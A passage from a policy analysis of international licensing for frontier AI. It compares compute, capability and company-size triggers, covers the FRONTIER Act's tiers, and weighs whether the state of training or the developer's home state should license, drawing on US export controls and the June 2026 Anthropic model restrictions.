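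Outsiders can check little of this. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, but it did not disclose the document, the test metrics or a starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The text was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In early November the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

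The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside experts to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers assess the evaluation standards, while government agencies keep the final decision. That would help within the United States, but a treaty partner would still have to take the American result on trust. It is sensible to keep the tests secret, because developers could train their models on a published test and attackers could learn from it. States that want a common capability trigger would therefore need to share the tests with one another without publishing them.

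### Licensing the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these measurement problems by regulating companies. Their sample definition covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They do not argue for licensing in particular. Developers that meet the definition could face anything from a duty to publish safety information to supervision like that of nuclear power plants.

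Ball and Ramakrishnan give two main reasons for basing the trigger on a developer's spending rather than a model's training compute. Companies change more slowly than models, so legislators would have to revise a spending figure less often than a FLOP figure. And much of the danger comes from how a company works. A developer can fail to guard a valuable training method against foreign spies, hire a saboteur, or combine two models that are harmless separately. Licensing each model would not address these failures. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, where one bad decision can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. A medicine, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory.

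A size trigger also suits a licensing treaty because it works before training. A company knows its budget for the year, so a state could require it to obtain a general license before it starts any large run. The state would not need to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. The threshold would also exempt startups and let a small authority concentrate on perhaps a dozen companies.

A developer could evade a spending trigger by splitting its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this by treating companies under common control as one, and that so few developers work at the frontier that a sham division would be easy to notice. This is persuasive within one country, but across borders each state would need the financial accounts of subsidiaries in other states, and a secretive government could refuse to supply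 them.

The harder objection is that dangerous models may come from small developers. At $2 an hour for an H100 and 40% utilization, $900 million buys about 6.5×10^26 FLOP. A company that spent its whole budget on chips could therefore far exceed 10^26 FLOP and remain below the $1 billion threshold. A much smaller company might get similar capabilities by building on someone else's model. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating large companies would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread well beyond the leading developers. They have no good answer for models from other developers, but suggest investing heavily in defending critical infrastructure. They also doubt that restrictions on using or possessing such models would work without intensive cooperation between countries. A treaty might provide that cooperation, but only if its own trigger covered small developers.

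Size triggers can also miss state projects. A military laboratory may have no revenue, and its spending may be hidden in a classified budget. Other treaty members could not verify either figure, though they might be able to see the power supply and cooling equipment of a large data center. A treaty that used a size trigger would need to name government laboratories separately, and each state would then be licensing its own laboratories.

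### The tiers in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July as H.R. 9925, combines company size with compute. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model) that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications. Any company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. Two higher tiers depend on the company's finances over the previous 36 months.

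| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A company must pass both financial tests to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that has raised and spent $3 billion but sold nothing therefore stays in the lowest tier, even if it has trained one of the world's most capable models. If it belongs to a large group, its affiliates' revenue may move it up. A company that has spent $20 billion without starting a training run above 10^26 operations is outside all three tiers. Anthropic's June framework also has a compute threshold, but then requires only high revenue or high spending, not both. It would therefore cover the laboratory without sales if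 the laboratory spent over $1 billion a year.

The bill's financial thresholds are easier to reach than they look because they are totals over three years. The first, $1 billion over 36 months, averages about $333 million a year. A company that spends $400 million annually reaches $1.2 billion in that time and meets the first threshold, but falls far short of Ball and Ramakrishnan's annual figure. But the bill counts only past spending. A new company that borrows $2 billion and immediately starts a huge training run would not yet count as large under the bill, while Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition would cover it because it also counts planned spending. A treaty that used developer size to trigger a training license would need to count planned spending too.

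Drafters should also define "affiliate" carefully. The FRONTIER Act's definition mentions control through an intermediary but not direct control. Read literally, it could leave out a parent company that owns the developer directly, which its sponsors probably did not intend.

The bill requires a government license for independent verification organizations, but not for developers. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, all frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and notify the government of serious safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit, and very large ones must hire a licensed verification organization. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, internal use or release after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, but a developer could proceed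 until such a suspension.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains that an earlier draft of the bill applied the $50 million revenue test to every frontier developer, whereas California, New York and Illinois used revenue only to identify large ones. The sponsors adopted the states' approach in the July bill.

A Commerce Department official could change the thresholds again by regulation, but only by raising them. The official must review them at least every two years, and an increase takes effect no earlier than 180 days after publication. Under the bill, the official must choose the level that best separates dangerous models and developers from the rest, taking advances in algorithmic efficiency into account. Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold. At the threefold annual rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take about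 1.1×10^25 in two years, and only Congress could lower the threshold to include it. A country with such a law could follow a treaty annex that reduced the threshold each year only if its legislature acted every time.

### Compute first, then tests

Using compute and capability for different purposes would reduce many of the difficulties. A developer planning a training run above a set number of FLOP would have to submit the model for testing, and the results would determine whether it needs a license for internal use and release. *Beyond Training* (2026) supports this use of compute, describing compute thresholds as a useful pre-screen that cannot by itself govern what happens after training. The design also fits the general advice of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which treats a threshold as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure.

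The EU's AI Act already uses a trigger based partly on capability, although it does not require a license. As the Institute for Law & AI explains, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel.

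A screen at 10^25 FLOP would send the imaginary weather model for testing and then exempt it. The imaginary hacking model, at 5×10^24 FLOP, would not be tested. States could lower the screen to 10^24 FLOP, since a short test is a lighter burden than a license. Training a model of that size costs about $1.4 million in chip time, so the lower screen would cover many more models. A power like the Commission's to call in smaller models would catch some of those still below the screen, if someone noticed them before release.

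*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the pause-button plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would use broad capability tests to adjust the compute threshold over time. If models just above 10^25 FLOP started to reach a worrying level of capability, members would have reason to lower the threshold before models below it did the same. The paper rejects tests for dangerous capabilities as the main trigger because they miss dangers that nobody has thought of. For the same reason, a good test result should not exempt a model from later monitoring.

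The combined design still leaves training unlicensed unless states add a separate compute or size trigger for it. If a developer must wait for the authority to classify its model before using it, the wait is a short licensing procedure. A deadline would keep the wait short, but the treaty would have to specify whether the developer may use the model if the authority misses the deadline.

States would then have to agree on the compute figure, the dangerous capabilities and the score that counts as dangerous for each. They would need a confidential stock of tests, minimum standards for elicitation and access, and a body that could replace tests once models had learned them. They would also need a rule for changes after testing, because a new tool or further training can give an exempt model new abilities. Disagreements between testers would be the most difficult problem politically. If one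 state's tests put a model above the threshold and another's put it below, the treaty could make the higher result binding until a joint retest. But the developer's home government might not accept that a foreign testing laboratory could delay its company's release.

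## Licensing by the state where training takes place

Whichever trigger a treaty uses for training, some state has to apply it. An obvious candidate is the state where training takes place, because its officials can enter the data center, count the chips and read the electricity meter. They can also cut the power if a developer trains without a license or breaks the license's terms. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can switch off all the chips in a facility from a single point.

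The state where training takes place can also act before anyone outside the company has used the model, by refusing permission for the training run or stopping it partway. A state where the model is used usually gets its first chance to act when the company offers the finished model to customers.

Other governments are also less likely to dispute a claim to jurisdiction based on territory than one based on nationality or effects. They may object to the terms of a license, but they can hardly deny that a state may regulate a building on its own soil. Nuclear regulators already license foreign companies on this basis. Russia's Rosatom owns the Akkuyu nuclear power station in Turkey, but the project needs licenses from the Turkish regulator.

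The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a similar arrangement for AI. Developers would notify their "host government" or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing power would check the notification before giving the developer access to the chips. The Board thinks this could support a licensing system, in which the supplier would have to wait for approval rather than just proof of notification. A treaty would need a clearer term than "host government", which could mean the government of the country where the developer has its offices or of the country where the data center is.

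### Who reports and who approves under Article IV

Article IV of Scher and colleagues' draft treaty regulates training. Before any run above the draft's approval threshold begins, the member state must report it to the treaty's technical body, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China, physically present at the training facility, must then approve the run in writing before it starts. They check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, and either country can refuse or demand changes. The technical body can later ask for copies of the model and order a pause if the model shows worrying capabilities.

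The state where training takes place would therefore have to report the training run and give the inspectors access, but it would not decide whether the run could start. If a French company wanted to train a model in Lyon, the United States and China would make that decision. Article IV does not require a French license, though France could add one under its own law.

Another version of the article, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the decision to an international agency. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the developer may go ahead, unless the agency has given notice that it needs more time. Other countries would find an international agency easier to accept than an American and a Chinese veto, but a busy agency could let a training run start without reviewing it.

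In both versions, a member must report runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction" and must not allow such an entity to exceed the ban. Scher and colleagues define 20 terms in their draft, but not "jurisdiction". The phrase refers to the entity that conducts the run, not to where the computers are, which leaves several ordinary cases unclear.

Suppose a company from state A owns a data center in state B and trains a model there. Both states have jurisdiction, B because the company operates on its territory and A because the company is its national. If "jurisdiction" is read broadly, both must report the run. Suppose instead that the company only rents chips from a firm in B and controls the training from its offices in A. B might conclude that the local firm supplies computers but does not conduct the run, while A might take "jurisdiction" to mean territory. Neither state would then report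 the run. It is also unclear who should report a run in a data center on a foreign military base.

Other parts of the draft fit licensing by the state of training better. A member that discovers an unreported run must halt it. The state of training can do this by cutting the power, while the home state can only order its company to stop. The approval procedure also assumes there is a facility for the inspectors to visit.

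The Chemical Weapons Convention, in separate clauses, requires each member to prohibit anyone on its territory from doing what the convention forbids and to extend its criminal law to its nationals abroad. To make the state where training takes place responsible for licensing, a treaty could oblige each member to require a license for any run that uses computers on its territory, regardless of who owns the computers or controls the run. This rule would cover training in rented and foreign-owned data centers, and a company's home state would have no duty to license either.

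### Finding the data centers

A state can inspect only the sites it knows about. Scher and colleagues consider data centers with more than 100,000 H100s hard to hide, and many of these already appear in public reports. They think intelligence services can probably also find sites with about 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly estimate that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, roughly the power 10,000 H100s draw.

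That estimate is based on a single open study, in which Joshua Clymer built a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed the four smaller ones, of between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that one study cannot establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

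Satellite detection of large computing clusters is useful for enforcing a license threshold of 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to complete a training run of that size. To finish in 100 days at the same utilization, a developer would need about 29,000 H100s, which a satellite can detect if they are all at one site.

A satellite image does not show who is using the chips or what for. Outsiders can learn more from public records about who owns chips than about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite one database that traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and another that locates facilities holding only 15% of the chips, though its compilers looked only for large sites. The government of the state where the chips are located can learn much more, because it can require owners to declare them and compare the declarations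 with sales records. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each member would have 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100s, including its location and, where available, serial numbers, and would update the register every 90 days.

### Training in several places at once

The case for licensing by the state where training takes place is simplest when all the computers are in one country, but they don't have to be. When a run is divided between data centers, each site usually holds a full copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the data. After every batch, the sites exchange their results and update every copy in the same way, which requires very fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 this way over home internet connections would take about 5,000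 years.

Newer methods let each site train alone for many steps before it exchanges anything. If θ is the shared model at the start of a round, θ_m is the version that site m has reached by the end, and M is the number of sites, the new shared model is

θ_new = θ − α × (1/M) × Σ(θ − θ_m).

The sum adds up the changes at all the sites, and α sets how much of the average change to apply. When α is 1, the new model is the average of the sites' versions. If the sites take 30 steps between exchanges, they exchange results a thirtieth as often as they would if they did so after every step. They can also compress what they send.

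Companies have tested both approaches over long distances. In 2025 NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B, a language model with 340 billion parameters, on about 3,000 chips in two data centers roughly 1,000 kilometers apart. Training ran at more than 96% of the speed that 3,072 chips had reached in a single data center. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google used the newer kind of method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

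The largest well-documented run over the ordinary internet is more recent. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters that an open pool of contributors trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. A blockchain system rewarded them for the computing power they supplied. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives about 4.8×10^23 FLOP, roughly a two-hundredth of 10^26. At least 70 participants contributed during the run, with an average of 17 at a time. In each round their computers trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged results for about 70 seconds, so communication took only 5.5% of the time. The model did better than Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B on some tests and worse on others, although Meta had used nearly twice as much data.

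Distance can also reduce how much a model learns from each operation. According to Epoch AI, dividing a run among eight sites instead of one has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times the compute of a central run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on Google's method, reports that training with eight groups of chips produced benchmark scores comparable to those from ordinary training, for models of up to 9 billion parameters. The two findings may be compatible, because benchmark scores can be too coarse to reveal a loss of the size Epoch AI estimates for eight sites. Either way, a developer with a good reason to use several sites could accept a loss that small.

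None of this proves that anyone has trained a frontier model across a border. NVIDIA's test used two sites, Google's regions were all in the United States, and Lidin and colleagues do not name the countries their participants worked from. An earlier model, INTELLECT-1, was trained in 2024 on computers on three continents, but it had only 10 billion parameters and its training took about 6×10^22 FLOP.

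Developers already train frontier models across more than one data center. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that several frontier models were trained this way, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* says that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings. Microsoft is connecting data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they can work on a single job, according to its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*.

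The main reason to split a training run across distant sites is electricity, since few places can supply a single site with several gigawatts. Epoch AI modeled a 10-gigawatt run across 23 American sites on a 4,800-kilometer cable network. Exchanging results between sites would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days, and the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centers. A network of that length could also connect several European countries. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large sites for as long as they can get the power, partly because getting permits for many sites is complicated. A treaty that exempted split runs, or made them easier to license, would give companies a reason to split them anyway.

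### Counting the whole run

In the four-state example, the training run uses 6×10^25 FLOP in state B and 5×10^25 in state C. If each state counts only the computation on its own soil, both amounts fall below the states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and neither state requires a license. The whole run takes 1.1×10^26 FLOP, so it would have needed a license if it had taken place entirely in either state.

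A lower threshold would catch this particular run, but a developer could divide the next one among more states. The better solution is to count by model:

*A training run includes all the computation used to train the same model, at the same time or in succession, wherever the computers stand. If the total exceeds the threshold, every state in which part of the run takes place must require a license for that part.*

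Under this rule B and C both count 1.1×10^26 FLOP, and both require a license. The words "or in succession" cover a developer that starts the model in B, moves it to C and finishes it there. Scher and colleagues come close to this rule, because they define a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters, without mentioning a place. But they do not state how members should add up their figures.

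B and C would also have to measure computation in the same unit. Douillard reports that Google's method can combine different generations of chips in one run, so B's site might use 8-bit numbers and C's 16-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues would have every state calculate both the raw number of operations and the equivalent in 16-bit operations, and use the higher figure. Divided runs are less efficient, so the total may slightly overstate their capability, but this error only subjects a few extra models near the threshold to licensing.

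B's inspectors cannot measure what happens in C. The developer would have to declare all its sites in advance, and the states would compare their measurements with the declared total. If each site holds a full copy of the model, B has a further check, because its inspectors can see the number of parameters and use it with the number of training tokens to estimate the size of the whole run. If the estimate is 1.1×10^26 operations and B's chips performed only 6×10^25, the rest must have taken place elsewhere. The developer could still understate the number of tokens, so B would also want to see C's figures.

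Dividing a run also makes it harder for one state to stop. Google designed its method to continue when hardware fails, and in tests training continued after whole groups of chips were lost. If C withdrew its permission and cut off the electricity, the developer would still have a full copy of the model in B and could continue with a little over half its computing power. If one state suspends its part of a run, the others should therefore have to suspend theirs too, at least until they have agreed on the reason.

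A run of this size is easier to detect. To finish in 90 days at 40% utilization, the developer would need about 19,000 H100s in B and 16,000 in C. Each site would draw more than 10 megawatts, so it would be large enough for satellites to find.

Training runs distributed over the ordinary internet fit this system badly. If a model had seventeen contributors in seventeen countries, it would need seventeen licenses, each for a small part of the work. The treaty could instead let small contributors rely on a license from one state, but someone would have to identify them all. Such runs currently use far less than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that their size has grown about twentyfold a year. At that rate, they would grow from the size of Covenant-72B to 10^26 FLOP in less than two years, but it is doubtful that this growth can continue. A network with the computing power of Folding@home, the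 largest volunteer computing project so far, could complete only about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. But one with as much investment as the Bitcoin network could reach 3×10^27.

### Foreign developers and the state of training

A state may host a large data center without knowing much about the company that uses it. Suppose state B is a small country with cheap electricity, and the developer's engineers, directors and safety records are all in state A. B's officials may never have assessed a frontier model. They cannot compel witnesses in A to answer questions, and they may struggle to collect a fine. The developer can also rent chips in another country for its next training run, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists among the weaknesses of hardware-based verification.

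But State B controls the training site, so the developer has to satisfy B before it can start. B can demand the same code, data and compute estimate that Article IV requires, and refuse a license if the developer withholds them. It can also hold the data center's owner responsible for any unlicensed run. 10,000 H100s cost more than $300 million at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16, so an owner with that many in B has good reason to turn away a customer without a license.

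This addresses the worry about leverage better than the worry about knowledge. B can get the documents but may not be able to judge them, and it may be inclined to approve a run that brings in rent and taxes. Scher and colleagues supply the expertise by bringing in American and Chinese inspectors, but this takes the decision away from B. A milder solution would require B to get an opinion from the treaty's technical body before it decides, and to publish its reasons if it disagrees.

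B's control also ends quickly once training ends. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send abroad in about 27 minutes. Turkey can supervise the Akkuyu power station for as long as it operates, but B can do nothing to a model that has left the country. If B wants the developer to test the model before using it, the training license must forbid the developer from moving it out of the data center until B has accepted the results.

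## Licensing by the developer's home state

A developer rarely relocates, whereas a finished model can be transferred out of its data center in half an hour. The developer's directors, engineers, safety records and much of its money are usually in its home state. If the developer in the four-state example breaks the terms of a license, state A can seize its records, question its executives, fine it or prosecute the people responsible, even though all the training took place in B and C.

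A single authority could also follow the model from training to release. If A's authority had licensed the training, it would already know the code, the data and the early test results when the developer applied to use the model internally or release it. If A counted the whole training run, the developer could not avoid a license by dividing the work between B and C, and it would need one training license instead of two. If the developer rented chips in a fifth country for its next model, it would still apply to the same officials.

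The home state, A, has less authority at a data center in another state, B. Officials from A cannot enter a building in B without B's consent, so they would have to trust the developer's figures unless B helped. A treaty could require states that host training runs to measure them, send the home state the results and cut the data center's electricity if the home state asks. B would then need inspectors, but it would not have to judge whether the model was safe.

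It is harder to make the home state strict. The developer pays taxes and employs people there, and the state's armed forces may use the developer's models, while much of the harm from a bad licensing decision could fall on other countries. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so two governments would issue nearly all the licenses. Scher and colleagues' draft also relies on those two governments, but it has them check each other's companies. Under home-state licensing, each would check only its own.

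### Which state is the home state

One company can have several possible home states, depending on the test:

- **Incorporation** points to the state under whose law the founders registered the company.
- **Headquarters** points to the state from which senior managers run it.
- **Ultimate parent** points to the state of the company at the top of the chain of ownership. A treaty must still specify whether the parent's incorporation or its headquarters counts.
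- **Effective control** points to the state of whoever can actually decide what the company does, for example through votes, contracts or a right to appoint directors.

All four can disagree about one company, as in this invented case.

| Test | Fact about the developer | Home state |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Its founders registered it in Dublin | Ireland |
| Headquarters | Its executives work in Singapore | Singapore |
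| Ultimate parent | A group incorporated and headquartered in Tokyo owns 60% of its shares | Japan |
| Effective control | An investor in New York has a contractual right to appoint most of its directors | United States |

International law has traditionally favored the place of incorporation as the test of a company's home state. Barcelona Traction was a Canadian company that supplied electricity in Spain, and most of its shareholders were Belgian. After Spanish courts declared it bankrupt, Belgium sued Spain on the shareholders' behalf. The International Court of Justice rejected the claim in 1970 because the right to protect a company normally belongs to the state where it is incorporated and has its registered office.

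In 2006 the International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts rules of international law, proposed an exception to the rule that a company has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated. If foreigners control the company, it has no substantial business in that state, and its management and financial control are both in one other state, then that other state counts as its state of nationality. These rules determine which government may bring a claim on a company's behalf, so the drafters of a licensing treaty could choose a different test.

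Incorporation is the easiest test to apply, since an official can look it up in a register, but companies often choose where to incorporate for tax or legal convenience. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, has its headquarters in Hangzhou, but its parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. A treaty that relied on the parent's place of incorporation would make the Cayman Islands responsible for licensing one of China's main AI developers.

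Effective control is the hardest test to apply, because the largest shareholder may not be in charge. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of its shares and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation about 26%, but the Foundation could appoint and remove the directors. Both are American, so the home state is the same either way. If they came from different countries, officials would have to read the company's governing documents to determine which one controlled it. When a company is a national of one state but effectively controlled by another, the rules on seabed mining require both states to sponsor it, which avoids choosing between them.

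The case for home-state licensing is strongest for the state where a developer has its headquarters, because that state can reach the managers and the records. Using headquarters works less well if a company spreads its managers across several countries. Banking regulators learned this from the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which was registered in Luxembourg but had much of its management in London and its main owners in Abu Dhabi. No single authority supervised the whole group, and regulators closed it in 1991 after finding massive fraud. The European Union later required banks to keep their head office in the member state where they are registered. An AI treaty could require the same of any developer that wants a license. States would then only have to settle whether the location of the parent company should matter.

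### Export controls and foreign subsidiaries

US export controls are the nearest working example of licensing that follows companies across borders. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. The controls cover sending a controlled item abroad, sending it from one foreign country to another, and changing its user or use within a foreign country. They do not cover training, so a company needs no export license to train a model of any size on chips it already has in the United States.

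The Biden administration also tried to control the transfer of finished models. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required developers to get a license before sending the unpublished weights (parameters) of certain advanced models abroad. It applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but did not require a license to create them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed most of it in November 2026.

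The controls on AI chips already cover foreign subsidiaries. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that since November 2023 exporters have needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, wherever the company itself is. Group D:5 lists countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore counts as Chinese. Without the parent test, the Beijing company could order chips through a subsidiary in a country with no chip controls.

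A licensing treaty would need a parent test for a similar reason. The developer in state A could set up a subsidiary in another country, with its own managers and engineers, and have it train the next model. Under the incorporation and headquarters tests, the subsidiary's home state would be that country, so A would lose its authority over the training. A parent test would let A keep that authority.

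The subsidiary's own government may object to control by the parent's home state. In June 1982 the United States extended its ban on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. France ordered Dresser France, whose parent was in Texas, to deliver its compressors anyway, and the company obeyed because its factory and managers were in France. The United States punished the subsidiary by cutting it off from American goods, but lifted the pipeline ban that November. A treaty could prevent such a clash by requiring the states that host subsidiaries to enforce the decisions of the parent's home state.

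### The letter of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the United States used export controls on an American developer's models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from distributing its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone late on 12 June.

The order was an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a license for a certain kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. This letter covered foreigners everywhere, including those in the United States. Even Anthropic's foreign employees needed a license,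 according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, another US company prompted the letter by warning officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. Anthropic disabled the models for Americans too because it could not block only foreigners at short notice.

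On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

The episode is good evidence that a developer's home state can cut off access to a model worldwide. The United States sent one letter to one company, and within hours users in every country lost access to two models. State B in the four-state example could not have done this after training, and state D could have blocked the models only in D. The second letter resembled a staged release license, in which an authority admits a few groups of users before the public. The home state did not always need a formal order. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer limited the release of its new models to a small group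 of partners at the government's request.

But the letter is a poor example of licensing procedure. The government did not publish it or explain why it applied only to Anthropic. Just Security mentions speculation that officials had singled the company out, since the Pentagon had named it a supply-chain risk in February. A treaty could reduce such suspicions by requiring the home state to give its reasons to other members and treat similarly capable models alike. It could still allow emergency suspensions but require the authority to explain them within a few days.

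### Whether access to a model is an export

The legal basis for the letter was also doubtful. US rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". A foreign Anthropic employee who works directly with the weights probably receives technology in this sense, but a customer who only gets answers from the model may not.

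Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this kind of access counts as a release, because the customer never sees the model's weights, design or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access alone does not release a technology. It had also concluded in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software on a server is not an export if the user receives no code or technology. Mayer Brown adds that Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS authority over remote access. The bill suggests that BIS lacks this authority now but does not prove it, since legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

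The best argument for the department's position is distillation, which can give a foreign company part of a model's ability without access to its weights. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the rules on deemed exports do not cover that version. By the same logic, access to a model should not count as a release merely because someone might distill it.

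The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's individual answers might count as technology. For example, an answer that explained how to make a controlled missile part could be a controlled item, and the user would certainly have received it. But the letter required a license for the two models, without mentioning particular answers or specifying which controlled items they could help someone make.

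Even if access is an export, the letter may have been too broad. One of the two provisions it cited covers military-intelligence users and uses in listed countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern about such users, but finds no precedent for a license requirement covering every foreign person. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It fits a new AI model better, but it does not settle whether access is an export.

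Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the letter. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never have to rule on the letter.

A treaty could avoid the problem by listing the activities that need a license: training a model, using it inside the company, giving outsiders access to it, and publishing its weights. Each state would then have to put that list into its own law instead of stretching the word "export". Publication needs a separate entry because US export controls generally exempt published software. The developer would need the license before publishing the weights, because the home state cannot recall them afterward.

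### The remote-access rule of 19 November 2026

The Commerce Department then issued a rule on foreign developers' remote use of American chips. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could often rent them in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to the same 2009 opinion, in which BIS concluded that its rules did not cover providing computing power remotely. BIS (2026) said the new rule would stop customers from using data centers in third countries to get around the chip restrictions.

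Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main provision. Anyone who exports advanced chips, sends them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country needs a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to supply more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. A company is from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. The provision largely avoids the dispute over remote access because the license is for moving the chips or changing their use.

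TPP measures a chip's capacity:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × length of each number in bits.

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. It performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, so its TPP is the same. TPP therefore removes much of the ambiguity between 8-bit and 16-bit operations that affects a FLOP threshold. About 760 H100s reach the threshold of 12,000,000, as do about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each.

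This figure does not depend on how long the chips run or what they do, unlike a FLOP threshold for training. At 40% utilization, 760 H100s would take just over a year to complete 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to complete 10^26. The rule thus covers much smaller facilities than would need monitoring under a treaty with a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP. That many H100s draw less than one megawatt, too little to detect reliably by satellite, so enforcement depends mostly on sales records and rental contracts.

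The rule also covers "linked data centers", facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a single whole. Suppose a Beijing company rents 500 H100s in Malaysia and another 500 in Thailand. Each site supplies 7.9 million units, which is below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the rule applies because they supply a combined 15.8 million.

This resembles the treaty rule that would count a whole training run wherever the computers are, but it depends on whether buildings are connected rather than whether they are used to train the same model. If a developer trained a model first at one site and then at an unconnected one, the sites would not count as linked. Two operators might also rent chips to the same customer without knowing that it had connected their sites for a single run. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment to BIS on how it calculates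 the total. For a training license, counting by model would be clearer, because the developer knows which sites it uses.

The rule still applies to chips after their first sale. If a Malaysian data center buys chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, the change of use can require a license, even if the center's current owner had no part in the original sale. The rule also still covers American chips built into a foreign-made server, however small their share of the server's value.

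Data centers that already supplied such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one may face restrictions on future exports. Computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, is exempt if the operator files reports.

### Effects on other countries

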